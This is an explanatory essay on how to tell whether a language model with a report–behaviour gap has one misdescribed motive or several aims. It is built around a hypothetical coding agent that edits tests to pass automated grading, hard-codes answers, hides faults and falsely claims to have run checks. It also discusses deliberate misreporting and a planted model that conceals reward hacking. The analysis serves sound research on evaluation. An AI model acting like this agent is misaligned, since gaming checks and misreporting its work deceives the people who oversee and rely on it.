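# How to tell a misdescribed single motive from several aims in a language model

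## What are the two explanations when a model's words and actions disagree?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers usually train it in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts a very large body of mostly human writing well. In post-training, they adjust it further, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. The result is an assistant that follows instructions, writes code and answers questions about itself.

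A *self-report* is anything a model says about its own aims, reasons, values or likely behaviour. "I try to be honest" is a self-report, and so is "I changed that line because the loop ran once too often." Training shapes self-reports just as it shapes a model's other sentences. In pre-training, the model learns from many examples of people explaining themselves and from writing about AI systems. Post-training then favours some self-descriptions over others. A model may therefore call itself careful because it is careful, or because careful-sounding answers scored well in training. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave personality questionnaires to six models before and after post-training. After post-training, the models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic.

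A *report–behaviour gap* is a measured disagreement between a model's self-reports and what it does. Explaining such a gap requires the idea of an *aim*, which is an internal state that steers choices toward some outcome across different situations. Having an aim doesn't imply consciousness. A chess program has an aim in this sense if something inside it steers its moves toward winning from many different positions. The *motive* of an action is the aim behind it.

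### The coding agent

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a language model that can open files, change them and run programs. When users ask what it is trying to do, it says it aims to write correct code, and it usually does. But sometimes it can't get its code to pass one of the tests, the short programs that check whether code gives the expected result. It then edits the test so that the faulty code passes, for example by changing the expected value from 17 to 16. The company checks the logs and finds that the agent does this on tasks where a program grades the work by counting passed tests, but not on tasks where a person reads the code.

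One explanation, the *misdescribed single motive*, is that the agent's only aim is the passing score and it describes that aim wrongly. When a colleague reads the code, honest work is the surest way to a good mark, because the colleague would notice the altered 16. When a program does the counting, altering the test takes less effort. On this view, the agent's statement about itself is always false, even when its code is excellent. This could happen because the state that steers the agent's choices doesn't affect what it says about them. The agent could also have picked up the description from the way AI assistants generally talk, or training may have penalised answers like "I want the highest score."

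The other explanation is *plural aims*. The agent aims for correct code when a person reads it and for a high score when a program marks it. The agent's statement is then true of one aim but false of the other, so it is incomplete even though it sounds complete.

Both explanations fit every line of the logs, but the company should respond differently depending on which is true. If the agent only ever aimed at the score, its good conduct in front of colleagues doesn't show that it aims at correctness, and that conduct will probably lapse as soon as the colleagues read carelessly. If the agent has two aims, it does aim at correctness in some tasks, and the company needs to extend that aim to the tasks that a program marks.

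### People who give the wrong reasons

Psychologists found a similar problem in people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a mock consumer survey in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the interviewer asked why, none of them mentioned the position of the stockings, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually all of them denied that it had mattered.

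Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people have to give a reason but can't see what moved them, they rely on common theories about what causes what. People commonly think of knit and sheerness as reasons to like a stocking, but not its place on a table, so they cite the knit. Such a report is still right when the common theory happens to fit the case.

Nisbett and Wilson report an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that tested this idea more sharply. Women read a long file on a job applicant and judged how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. The experimenters had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then rated how much such details had swayed them. A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how the details would sway a person. The two groups' ratings correlated at between .77 and .99.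 Both groups were very accurate about the judgment of intelligence, with ratings that correlated with the true effects at .94 for the readers and .98 for the other group. For the other judgments, the readers' correlations with the true effects were near zero or negative, from −.31 to .14.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could have guessed from a general description of the situation. The rule applies equally to machines. The coding agent's claim that it aims at correct code is therefore very weak evidence of self-knowledge, even if the claim is true, because anyone would guess that about a coding assistant.

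The stocking experiment has weak points, and Nisbett and Wilson admitted some of them. People may have known that position affected their choice but denied it to avoid looking silly. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 to testing individual reports against effects that show up only across a group. A shopper who took the right-most pair and praised the knit might have been telling the truth. This objection has less force for a language model, because researchers can run the same model on the same question hundreds of times and measure an effect within that model.

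In the best-known reply, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report reliably on information they were attending to while doing a task. Errors come when an experimenter asks about something they never attended to, so they have to infer an answer. For example, someone who has just solved a puzzle might agree that she used subgoals, but this is weak evidence that she remembers using them. If she immediately names particular subgoals that fit the other evidence of how she solved it, her answer is hard to explain unless she remembers them.

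This argument supports trusting much verbal evidence, but less of it when the evidence is about motives. Ericsson and Simon themselves noted that people may often lack direct access, or any access, to their reasons for what they do. If a person made the coding agent's statements, their argument would defend "I changed the expected value to 16" but leave "I changed it because the test was mistaken" in doubt. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have misread the stocking case, because it asked people for the causes of their decision, when the proper target of introspection is the process of deciding. Even if that is right, a question about a model's aims is a question about causes.

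A later experiment ruled out the possibility that the stated reason was the real one. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain a choice they had not made. Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that many participants missed the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. When Johansson's group later compared the wording of these explanations with that of ordinary ones, they found few systematic differences, so fluency is little help in spotting a made-up reason. Still, people may not invent everything. A 2021 study by Rebouillat and colleagues, which Šekrst and Geld also discuss, found that reports drew both on people's internal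 evidence about their decision and on outside feedback. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

### The gap in language models

Three studies from 2025 made early measurements of the gap between what models report and how they behave. The studies define "report" and "behaviour" quite differently.

Han and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with conduct in twelve post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in two standard questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" personality traits and one on self-regulation, and then took five behavioural tests adapted from human psychology. In a card game, for example, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with good cards earning points and bad ones losing them. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion,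 and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. They used research on people to predict which traits should go with which conduct. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in humans, where chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

The same researchers also told the models to adopt an agreeable personality. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy, which tends to accompany agreeableness in people, barely changed. In regressions predicting the assigned personality from a model's answers, the coefficient was 3.95 for the self-report and 0.03 for the behaviour. With another wording of the instruction, the behavioural coefficient rose to 0.32, still far below the effect on the self-reports. An instruction can therefore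 change how a model describes itself with little change in how it behaves.

That result is worrying for anyone who relies on questionnaires, but we can learn less from it about aims. The standard of comparison comes from people, and a model might have quite stable dispositions that don't match its questionnaire answers the way people's do. Even if the model's reports are poor guides, we still don't know whether its behavior on the five tests comes from one aim or several.

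Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, studied values instead of personality. They combined 12 countries with 11 social topics, such as work or religion, to get 132 scenarios, and paired each scenario with each of 56 values from a standard psychological list. For each pair they generated one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, 14,784 actions in all. Seven models stated how far they agreed with each value in each scenario and, in a separate task, picked one of the two actions. One model disagreed with the value "social power" for work in India, but picked the action of making the team's decisions and holding everyone to its own deadlines.

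How large the gap looks depends heavily on the measure. Shen and colleagues' main one is an F1 score, which in this set-up amounts to

F1 = 2b / (2b + m),

where b is the number of cases in which a model rejects a value both in words and in its choice, and m is the number of mismatches. The scores ran from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, with random answers expected to give about 0.3. These sound dreadful. But the formula leaves out all the cases in which a model endorses a value and acts on it, and those are the large majority. A plain count of mismatches gives between 14% and 19% of the 7,392 pairs, depending on the model.

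A more basic problem with treating this as a gap between words and deeds is that the "actions" are written descriptions of what someone does. The model chooses between two of them and carries out neither. One could fairly describe the study as comparing two kinds of self-report.

Some of its details suggest several aims. For the Philippines, the largest gap between GPT-4o-mini's words and actions concerned the value "choosing own goals", on which it was fairly consistent for the United States. Different values may steer the model in different settings. A single aim that the model never mentions, such as giving the answer that seems typical of the country named in the question, may also explain the whole pattern.

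Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, borrowed a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which people profess, and revealed preferences, which one infers from their choices. They wrote 23 general questions, each of which sets two principles against each other, and paired every question with concrete scenarios. When they asked GPT-4.1 whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, it said yes. It also swerved an imaginary car away from five pedestrians and into one other person. When the swerve would hit two people instead of one, it stayed on course, although that meant hitting the five. To put a number on such shifts, Gu and colleagues used

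D = |Pr(A given the context) − Pr(A)|,

where A is the principle the model favours in general, Pr(A) is how often it picks A across ten rewordings of the general question, and the other term is how often it picks A in the scenarios. D averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is more than a third of the whole scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped out of the comparison because it stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions.

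Gu and colleagues also computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It was 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini, and they took the difference as a sign that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply. That seems mistaken, because D and the divergence are both calculated from the same answer frequencies, and neither measures what happens inside the model. The divergence differs from D by giving more weight to shifts away from a near-unanimous starting point. A fall from 90% to 50% scores about 0.51 and a fall from 70% to 30% about 0.34, though D is 0.4 for both.

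They explain the gap by saying that context activates different principles, which is close to the idea of plural aims. Yet one of their examples looks more like a single misdescribed motive. They told GPT-4.1 that it was Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, and had it choose between a very attractive woman earning $70,000 and a plainer one earning $90,000. It chose the very attractive woman. When they made it Kate and offered the same choice among men, it chose the plainer, richer man. When they asked for a justification, it cited compatibility and long-term stability. The switch of gender had caused the change, but the justification didn't mention gender. This closely resembles the stocking experiment. The example is weak evidence, though, because the model was playing a character, and the accompanying general question asked whether *people* put looks before money, which is hardly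 a self-report.

### Why a gap leaves the question open

All three studies compare what a model says with what it chooses. A mismatch would appear if the model had misdescribed a single aim, but also if it had accurately described an aim that was not at work in the test. The company therefore can't tell which explanation is right by counting edited test files, however many it counts. It needs observations for which the two explanations make different predictions.

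Another possible explanation is that the coding agent is misreporting its aim deliberately. In that case it has accurate information about its aim but gives a false account because doing so serves that aim. For example, an agent that admitted to chasing the score might soon lose its access to the test files. Unlike in an honest mistake, the agent's accurate information about its aim helps produce the false report. Researchers can build such a model. Šekrst and Geld mention one, which Marks and colleagues described in 2025, that exploits flaws in the program that scores answers during training and conceals that it does so. They also point out that researchers know the truth about a hidden objective only when they planted it themselves. A planted case does not show how often ordinary models deliberately misreport their aims.

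The agent may also have no stable aim. It might edit tests when the instructions end with "make sure everything passes" and leave them alone when they end some other way, with nothing inside it steering toward any outcome. In that case, it would be a mistake to ask whether it has one aim or two. Han and colleagues lean toward this view, holding that language models lack intrinsic goals and consistent internal states, and that their conduct depends more on the prompt. Gu and colleagues' finding that small changes to a prompt can often flip a model's choice is consistent with this. But Han and colleagues' questionnaire results don't show that models lack aims. They looked for human traits and mostly failed to find them, but a model could lack all of those traits and still have an aim. For example, an agent that always pursued test scores could still give answers about its agreeableness that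 bore no relation to how it played a card game.

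## What would each explanation lead us to observe?

Whether the coding agent has one aim or two depends partly on what an aim may contain. If an aim may list what the agent wants in each context, every agent has exactly one aim, whatever it does. The coding agent's single aim would then be to write correct code when a person reads it and to get a high score when a program marks it, but those are two aims joined by "and".

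Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this trick into mathematical form. They were studying how a program could watch behaviour and infer a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action according to how good it is for the agent. Let π(s) be the action that an agent takes in situation s, and define

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

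An agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward under R will do what the original agent did. On this account, the original agent wants only to do whatever it does in each situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out this trick. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a description. Any complete account of an agent's aims and planning must contain enough information to reproduce its behaviour, and the trick adds almost nothing to that minimum. The accounts that people find reasonable, with recognisable goals and mistakes, tend to be longer.

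So we have to restrict aims on other grounds. We can reject aims that list contexts one by one, and require an aim to predict choices in situations that weren't used to formulate it. A list of forty situations with the preferred action for each fits forty observations perfectly, but it doesn't predict the choice in a forty-first. "It wants marks" is short and predicts behavior on any task that someone marks.

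### Counting the rankings behind a set of choices

Economists have a more exact way to count. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) ask how many rankings of the options it takes to explain someone's choices. Suppose a person picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. No single ranking fits, because it would have to put a above b, b above c and c above a. Two rankings are enough, since a > b > c explains the first two choices and c > a > b explains the third.

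Every pattern of choices has some explanation of this kind, since one could give each menu its own ranking. So Kalai and colleagues look for the smallest number of rankings that explains the whole pattern c, which they call r(c). With N options, r(c) is at most N − 1. To see why, let b be any option except the one the person picks from the full menu, and give each of the other N − 1 options a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the person picks something other than b, the ranking headed by that option explains the choice. If the person picks b, the menu can't be the full one, so some option x is missing, and b is the best available option on the ranking headed by x.

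They also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. An arbitrary pattern over twenty options will therefore nearly always need many rankings, so finding that two are enough would be informative. With three options, two rankings are always enough, so the same finding would give us almost no information.

In one of their examples, which resembles the coding agent's case, a person takes the most moral option unless it would require too great a sacrifice, in which case he takes the most selfish one. Suppose the agent picks the most correct code available unless that code would score below the pass mark, in which case it picks whatever scores highest. If its options are an honest patch that just passes and an edited test that earns full marks, it picks the patch. If we add a more correct rewrite that scores below the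 pass mark, it picks the edited test. No single ranking can produce both choices, because it would have to place the patch above the edited test in the first case and below it in the second.

Kalai and colleagues then change one detail. In the coding version, the agent would take the most correct code if it is correct enough, and otherwise the highest-scoring code. A single ranking reproduces these choices. It puts code above the correctness threshold first, in order of correctness, and everything else after that, in order of score. So a description that mentions two considerations doesn't prove that the agent has two aims.

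The count can also be far too high. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake may just want a big slice without looking greedy, yet explaining his choices among N slices takes log₂N rankings, rounded up, which is four for sixteen slices. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale takes more than 40 rankings when there are 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such a voter may be balancing two opposed considerations in every choice. Their method can't represent that compromise because it assigns only one ranking to each choice. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies models that combine several utility functions in each choice, and finds that, under an added assumption about scale, five "reasons" are generally enough for every "mistake" in the pattern.

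Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude, and note that an explanation is also more appealing when it is easy to say which ranking applies where. This suggests a working criterion that a model has two aims if two rankings and a short rule for switching between them predict its choices in new situations better than any single ranking of similar length.

### What separates the explanations

Both main explanations allow the coding agent to act differently when a person reads its code than when a program marks it. If the agent has a single motive that it misdescribes, we can predict when it will edit a test in either setting from how much the edit would raise its expected mark, and only its self-report doesn't fit its behaviour. If it has several aims, that prediction works when a program marks the task but fails when a person reads the code.

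The company's logs can't show which explanation is right, because they include no careless readers, only attentive ones and marking programs that an edit can fool. An agent that only wants marks will edit the test when the reader is careless, while an agent that wants correct code whenever a person reads it won't. Trying a marking program that detects edits would be less useful, because under either explanation an agent that wants a high score should leave the tests alone.

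This test works only if the agent switches aims according to who does the marking. Suppose instead that it aims for correct code when it expects scrutiny and for marks when it doesn't. It would then edit for the careless reader too, just like an agent that aims only for marks. To distinguish the two, the company could keep scrutiny high and let the agent choose between two programs that will earn the same mark, one of which has a fault that the marking scheme ignores. An agent that aims only for marks has no reason to prefer the sound program.

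The table gives the expected results of four tests under the two main explanations and the two rivals, deliberate misreporting and no stable aim.

| Test | Misdescribed single motive | Plural aims | Deliberate misreporting | No stable aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does behaviour follow one hidden variable across contexts? | Yes; the self-report is out of line | No; two variables, each tied to recognisable contexts | Usually yes; the report varies with what honesty would cost | No; small changes of wording matter as much as anything else |
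| Does changing the stated reason change behaviour? | Little, unless the change also affects the real aim | Yes where the stated aim governs, little elsewhere | Little; the agent may offer a new excuse | Sometimes, but irrelevant changes do as much |
| Do reports predict choices in new situations? | No better than an outsider's guess; errors lean one way | Yes where the reported aim governs, no elsewhere | Poorly where the truth is costly, better where it is harmless | Poorly, with no steady direction of error |
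| Does the disagreement persist without reporting pressure? | Yes if the cause is poor access or borrowed description; it shrinks if the cause was pressure | Yes for general questions; it may shrink when questions name each context | It shrinks if the agent believes the pressure has gone | Reports keep shifting |

If an agent says it edited a test because the test was mistaken, for instance, we can change the stated reason by proving to it that the test is right, then see whether the editing stops. The outsider's guess is the standard that Nisbett and Wilson used for people. It matters here because a borrowed description can sound personal. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and explain how it wrote it. Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had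 no means of doing. The most likely source of this claim is the many human accounts of writing in its training data.

Deliberate misreporting and a misdescribed single motive would produce much of the same behaviour, since one aim drives the agent in both cases. The agent's edits to tests, however many, will therefore do little to tell the two explanations apart. We have to look at its reports, and especially at whether they become more accurate when the agent has nothing to lose by being honest.

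### How belief, ability and noise imitate a second aim

A change of belief can look like a change of aim. Kalai and colleagues discuss an example from Luce and Raiffa in which a customer orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but orders steak when the menu also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes fits both choices, so it takes two. But the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a customer can learn about the kitchen from the menu. A kitchen that serves frog's legs can perhaps cook a good steak, so the customer may have wanted the better dinner both times and changed only their belief about the steak.

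The coding agent might likewise want correct code everywhere but believe that tests in automatically marked tasks are often faulty. In that case, changing 17 to 16 is, as far as it knows, an honest repair. To keep the agent's beliefs about the tests the same in both settings, the company should use the same task and state each time that someone has checked every expected value. The agent may not believe this, so the company should also ask it what the right output is before telling it who will mark the work. If the agent answers 17 and later changes the test to 16, it can't have thought it was making a repair.

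A difference in ability is easier to overlook, and it can look like a change of aim. An agent might edit a test whenever its honest attempts fail, whether a person or a program marks the work. If it fails at 2% of the tasks that people mark and 30% of the tasks that programs mark, it will edit tests at those rates even though its aim is the same. Using the same tasks in both settings removes most of the problem, but the agent also needs the same permissions in both, since it can only edit files it has access to.

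A stricter method is to make honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) does this with two sets of coding tasks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, by altering tests until they contradict the task's specification. One version changes a test that requires f(2) to equal 4 so that it requires 5. The other includes both tests, so no function that always returns the same answer for 2 can pass. If the company ran such tasks with a human reader and with a marking program, skill at writing correct code couldn't explain a difference between the two settings. But the design brings back the problem of belief, because an agent that cares about correctness might sensibly change the 5 back to a 4. The company would have to forbid edits to the tests in both settings and give the agent a way to report a faulty test.

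Noise arises because language models pick each fragment of text partly at random, to a degree controlled by a parameter called the temperature. Suppose the agent edits tests 10% of the time in both settings. The chance of seeing no edits in 20 human-read tasks is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Over 100 tasks, it is about 3 in 100,000. Researchers can reduce this noise by repeating the same tasks many times at the same temperature and comparing rates.

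Even with good estimates of the rates, one aim plus noise can produce quite mixed conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a common model in which an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For two options this gives

Pr(edit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is how much better editing is than honest work, by the standard of the agent's aim. If d is 2 for a program-marked task and −2 for a human-read one, the agent edits in 88% of cases with the program and 12% with the person. A strict count of rankings would treat the 12% as a sign of another aim. The model has its own weakness, which is that it expects mistakes to be random. If the agent makes the same mistake again and again, a researcher using this formula may take the mistake for a preference.

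Armstrong and Mindermann also show that for any account of an agent's aims and planning, there is another, about equally simple, in which both are reversed. An agent that wants low scores but always acts against its own wishes behaves exactly like one that wants high scores and pursues them, so no amount of behavioural evidence can distinguish the two. Most of us would dismiss the first account anyway, because we assume that agents usually have at least some success at getting what they want. That assumption seems sound, but it doesn't come from the data. Measurements inside a model may help, since the proof concerns only behaviour, but someone still has to decide which internal state counts as the aim.

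### An invented example of weighing the evidence

Suppose the company runs the trial with a careless reader, and the agent edits the test. The company can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change its opinion. For each explanation, it multiplies the probability it gave that explanation before the trial by the probability of an edit if the explanation is true. It then divides each product by the sum of the products. All the numbers below are invented.

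| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of an edit | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribed single motive | 35% | 80% | 0.28 | 53% |
| Plural aims | 35% | 20% | 0.07 | 13% |
| Deliberate misreporting | 15% | 80% | 0.12 | 23% |
| No stable aim | 15% | 40% | 0.06 | 11% |

A single motive was at first as likely as plural aims and is now four times as likely. The odds of a single motive over deliberate misreporting are still 7 to 3, because the company thought an edit was equally likely under both explanations.

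Now suppose the company repeats the trial on two more tasks and the agent edits both times. It is tempting to multiply 4 by 4 by 4 and conclude that the single motive is 64 times as likely as plural aims. But all three trials made the reader seem careless with the same sentence, "nobody will open the test files", and the agent may have read that as permission to change them. Say there is a 10% chance that it did, and that in this case it edits every time, whatever its aims. The probability of k edits in k trials is then

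0.1 + 0.9qᵏ,

where q is the chance of an edit if the agent did not read the sentence as permission. Setting q to 7/9 for the single motive and 1/9 for plural aims keeps the chances for one trial at 80% and 20%, as before. For three edits in a row, the formula gives 52% under the single motive and 10% under plural aims. The ratio is 5.2 to 1, nowhere near 64. After two trials it was 5.8, so the third edit slightly weakens the case, because an unbroken run of edits starts to look like the effect of the sentence.

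More trials with the same sentence won't help much. It would be better to drop the sentence and show the agent past reviews in which the reader missed obvious faults. Even then, both kinds of trial could share another flaw. For example, the agent might recognise them as tests. The company should therefore multiply the results only to the extent that it thinks their flaws are independent.

### Is it a mistake to ask how many aims a model has?

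Some researchers think that questions like this one treat a model too much like a person. Josh Batson of Anthropic, which develops Claude, compares a language model to a book. If pizza is the best food on page 5 of a book and pasta is the best on page 17, nobody asks which one the book really prefers. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports the comparison and the research that prompted it, which found that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and a separate one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true.

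In Batson's example, Claude uses one mechanism to know a fact and another to confirm it. This is a good reason not to assume unity, but the example is about facts, and separate mechanisms can serve a single aim, as when a car has two brake circuits that both stop it. The finding seems more important for self-reports. Claude might also use one mechanism to pursue an aim and another to describe it, which is what the misdescribed single motive requires.

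The comparison with a book also fails once the model acts. Page five stays the same whoever reads it, but the coding agent's behavior may change predictably when its reader becomes careless. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss an academic view related to Batson's, that language models transmit information as printing presses do. They defend it against the objection that models write new sentences, since those sentences might still inherit their meaning from human text. They think the view has more trouble when a model seems to refer to something new, which would be easier to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions.

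Another objection is that if the user is talking to a character, the model behind it may have no aims to count. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper leaves open how much the character explains, and covers views ranging from an outer agent that uses the Assistant as a puppet for its own ends to a neutral system that only runs the simulation.

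These views lead to different entries in the table. An outer agent with one aim, speaking through an agreeable Assistant, would be deliberately misreporting. A neutral system might play a careful colleague when a person reads the code and a contestant when a program scores it, which for the company amounts to several aims. In that case, making a human-read task look like a contest should lead the system to play the contestant and make the edits.

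The number of aims we find may depend on whether we count within each conversation or across the whole model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. By that standard, honest work in one conversation and an edited test in another might come from two agents with one aim each. That is a reasonable way to count when asking whom the user is talking to. But the company wants to know what its model will do in the next thousand conversations, so it should count across the whole model.

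Interpretationism poses the most direct challenge. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to speak and act in ways that make sense in light of them. An aim is then whatever best predicts behaviour, with no further fact about which aim is really there. Some counts of aims can still be better than others. Keeling and Street (2026), who argue from an interpretationist position in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, illustrate this with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. We could predict the game by supposing four minds, the two players and their two characters, but supposing only the players' minds works just as well. It works better when Roberta goes too far and Callum stops the game to discuss the rules,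 because the players' wish to keep the game going can explain that conversation and the characters can't.

Likewise, an interpretationist should prefer one aim for the coding agent if it predicts behaviour as well as two would, and should look hardest at cases where the usual arrangement breaks down, such as that of the careless reader. If the agent writes honest code there, the prediction based on the single aim of getting marks was wrong, whatever an aim turns out to be. Interpretationism makes a difference only if one aim and two predict the same behaviour in every possible case. An interpretationist would then say that there is no fact left to find, while someone who takes an aim to be an internal state could still look for two of them inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, want evidence about both a model's internal representations and its dispositions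 to act.

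## How can one hidden variable be told from two?

Nobody can observe an aim directly, so the company has to infer it from how the agent's actions vary together. A quantity inferred this way is called a *latent variable*, and the observed measures that reflect it are its *indicators*. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, and several of their methods also apply to the coding agent.

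Suppose the company writes 200 sets of standing instructions, some of which stress the mark while others hardly mention it. Under each set, the agent does the same batch of tasks. A program marks half of them, and a rather careless person reads the other half. For each set of instructions, the company records how often the agent

1. edits a test in a program-marked task,
2. hard-codes an answer in a program-marked task, with code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected output without working it out,
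3. leaves a fault it has found unmentioned in a human-read task,
4. claims in a human-read task to have run checks that it never ran.

We can detect an aim from these rates only if its influence on the agent varies. If the agent wanted marks equally strongly under all 200 sets of instructions, and cheating always helped equally, the rates would vary only by chance. The latent variable is therefore the strength of this influence, and the question is whether one such variable or two explain the four rates.

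### Multiplying pairs of correlations

The usual starting point is the *one-factor model*. The company first puts each rate on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. As VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, write it, indicator i is then

Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ,

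where η is the latent variable, εᵢ is random error unrelated to η, and λᵢ is the indicator's *loading*, which measures how strongly it depends on η.

If η also has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are uncorrelated with one another, any two indicators share only η, and their correlation is the product of their loadings, rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, edited tests and hard-coded answers correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

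Four indicators can form two pairs in three ways. If we multiply the correlations of the two pairs, each loading enters the product exactly once, whichever way we form them:

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃ = λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄ = 0.3024.

The difference between two of these products is called a *tetrad difference*. Under the one-factor model, every tetrad difference is zero, and the company can check whether this holds without knowing any of the loadings.

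Now suppose there are two latent variables, correlated at 0.3. One affects the two rates from program-marked tasks, and the other affects the two from human-read tasks. The correlations within each pair stay the same, but every correlation between a program-marked rate and a human-read one falls to 0.3 times its former value.

| Indicators | One latent variable | Two, correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
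| 1 and 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.63 | 0.189 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.48 | 0.144 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.54 | 0.162 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.56 | 0.168 |

The product r₁₂r₃₄ is still 0.3024, but r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ are both about 0.027. The company can also infer from this pattern that 1 and 2 share one variable and 3 and 4 share the other, because the large product pairs them that way.

The gap between the products shrinks quickly as the two variables become more alike, because the smaller products are ρ² times the larger one, where ρ is the correlation between the variables. At ρ = 0.95, r₁₃ falls only from 0.63 to 0.60. With 100 sets of instructions, the sampling error in r₁₃ is about 0.06, so the company could not reliably detect this drop.

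The tetrads can also fail to vanish when there is only one aim. Suppose the same program detects both edited tests and hard-coded answers, and it misses more of both under some instructions than others. The errors in indicators 1 and 2 are then correlated. If this adds 0.1 to the correlation between the indicators, r₁₂r₃₄ rises to 0.344 while the other products stay at 0.302. The company would do better to measure each habit with a separate tool.

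The test misses the second variable if three indicators reflect one variable and only the fourth reflects the other. With the same loadings and ρ = 0.3, all three products come to 0.091, since each contains exactly one correlation between indicators of different variables. All the tetrads vanish, and the fourth indicator looks like a weak indicator of the first variable, with a loading of 0.18 instead of 0.6. The test therefore needs at least two indicators of anything that might turn out to be separate.

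### Plotting one measure against another

A strong correlation between two measures doesn't show that a single variable lies behind them, because correlation only measures how closely points follow a straight line. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* (Titz, 2025) uses travel as an example. Longer journeys usually take longer, so distance and time correlate strongly, and a factor analysis would suggest a single factor behind them. But a traffic jam adds to the time without changing the distance. Titz also gives a small set of points in which moving one from (2, 1) to (3, 1) rules out a single variable, because another point lies at (2, 2) and between those two points one measure rises while the other falls. The correlation drops only from .96 to .89.

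*State-trace analysis*, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, drops the straight line. It plots one measure against another, with one point for each experimental condition. Suppose a single latent variable θ drives both measures, so that x = g₁(θ) and y = g₂(θ), and both rise as θ rises. We can then work back from x to θ and forward again to y:

y = g₂(g₁⁻¹(x)).

If both measures rise with θ, each is a rising function of the other, so the points must lie on one rising curve whatever the shapes of g₁ and g₂. If one measure rises with θ and the other falls, the points must lie on one falling curve. Either way the curve is *monotone*, meaning it never changes direction.

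Here are three invented conditions for the coding agent.

| Condition | Tests edited, program-marked | Faults unmentioned, human-read |
|---|---|---|
| A: instructions hardly mention marks | 10% | 5% |
| B: marks matter | 30% | 20% |
| C: marks matter a great deal, and a senior engineer will read the code | 50% | 12% |

The edit and fault rates both rise from A to B, which rules out a falling curve. From B to C the edit rate rises and the fault rate falls, which rules out a rising curve. If a single variable drove both rates upwards, it would have to be higher in C than in B to explain the edits, but lower to explain the faults. With only two conditions, the company couldn't have ruled out a monotone curve, because one can be drawn through any two points.

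Chance can also push a point off the curve. A drop from 20% to 12% could easily be luck with 100 tasks per condition, but with 400 it is about three times its standard error.

### Why a dissociation doesn't prove two variables

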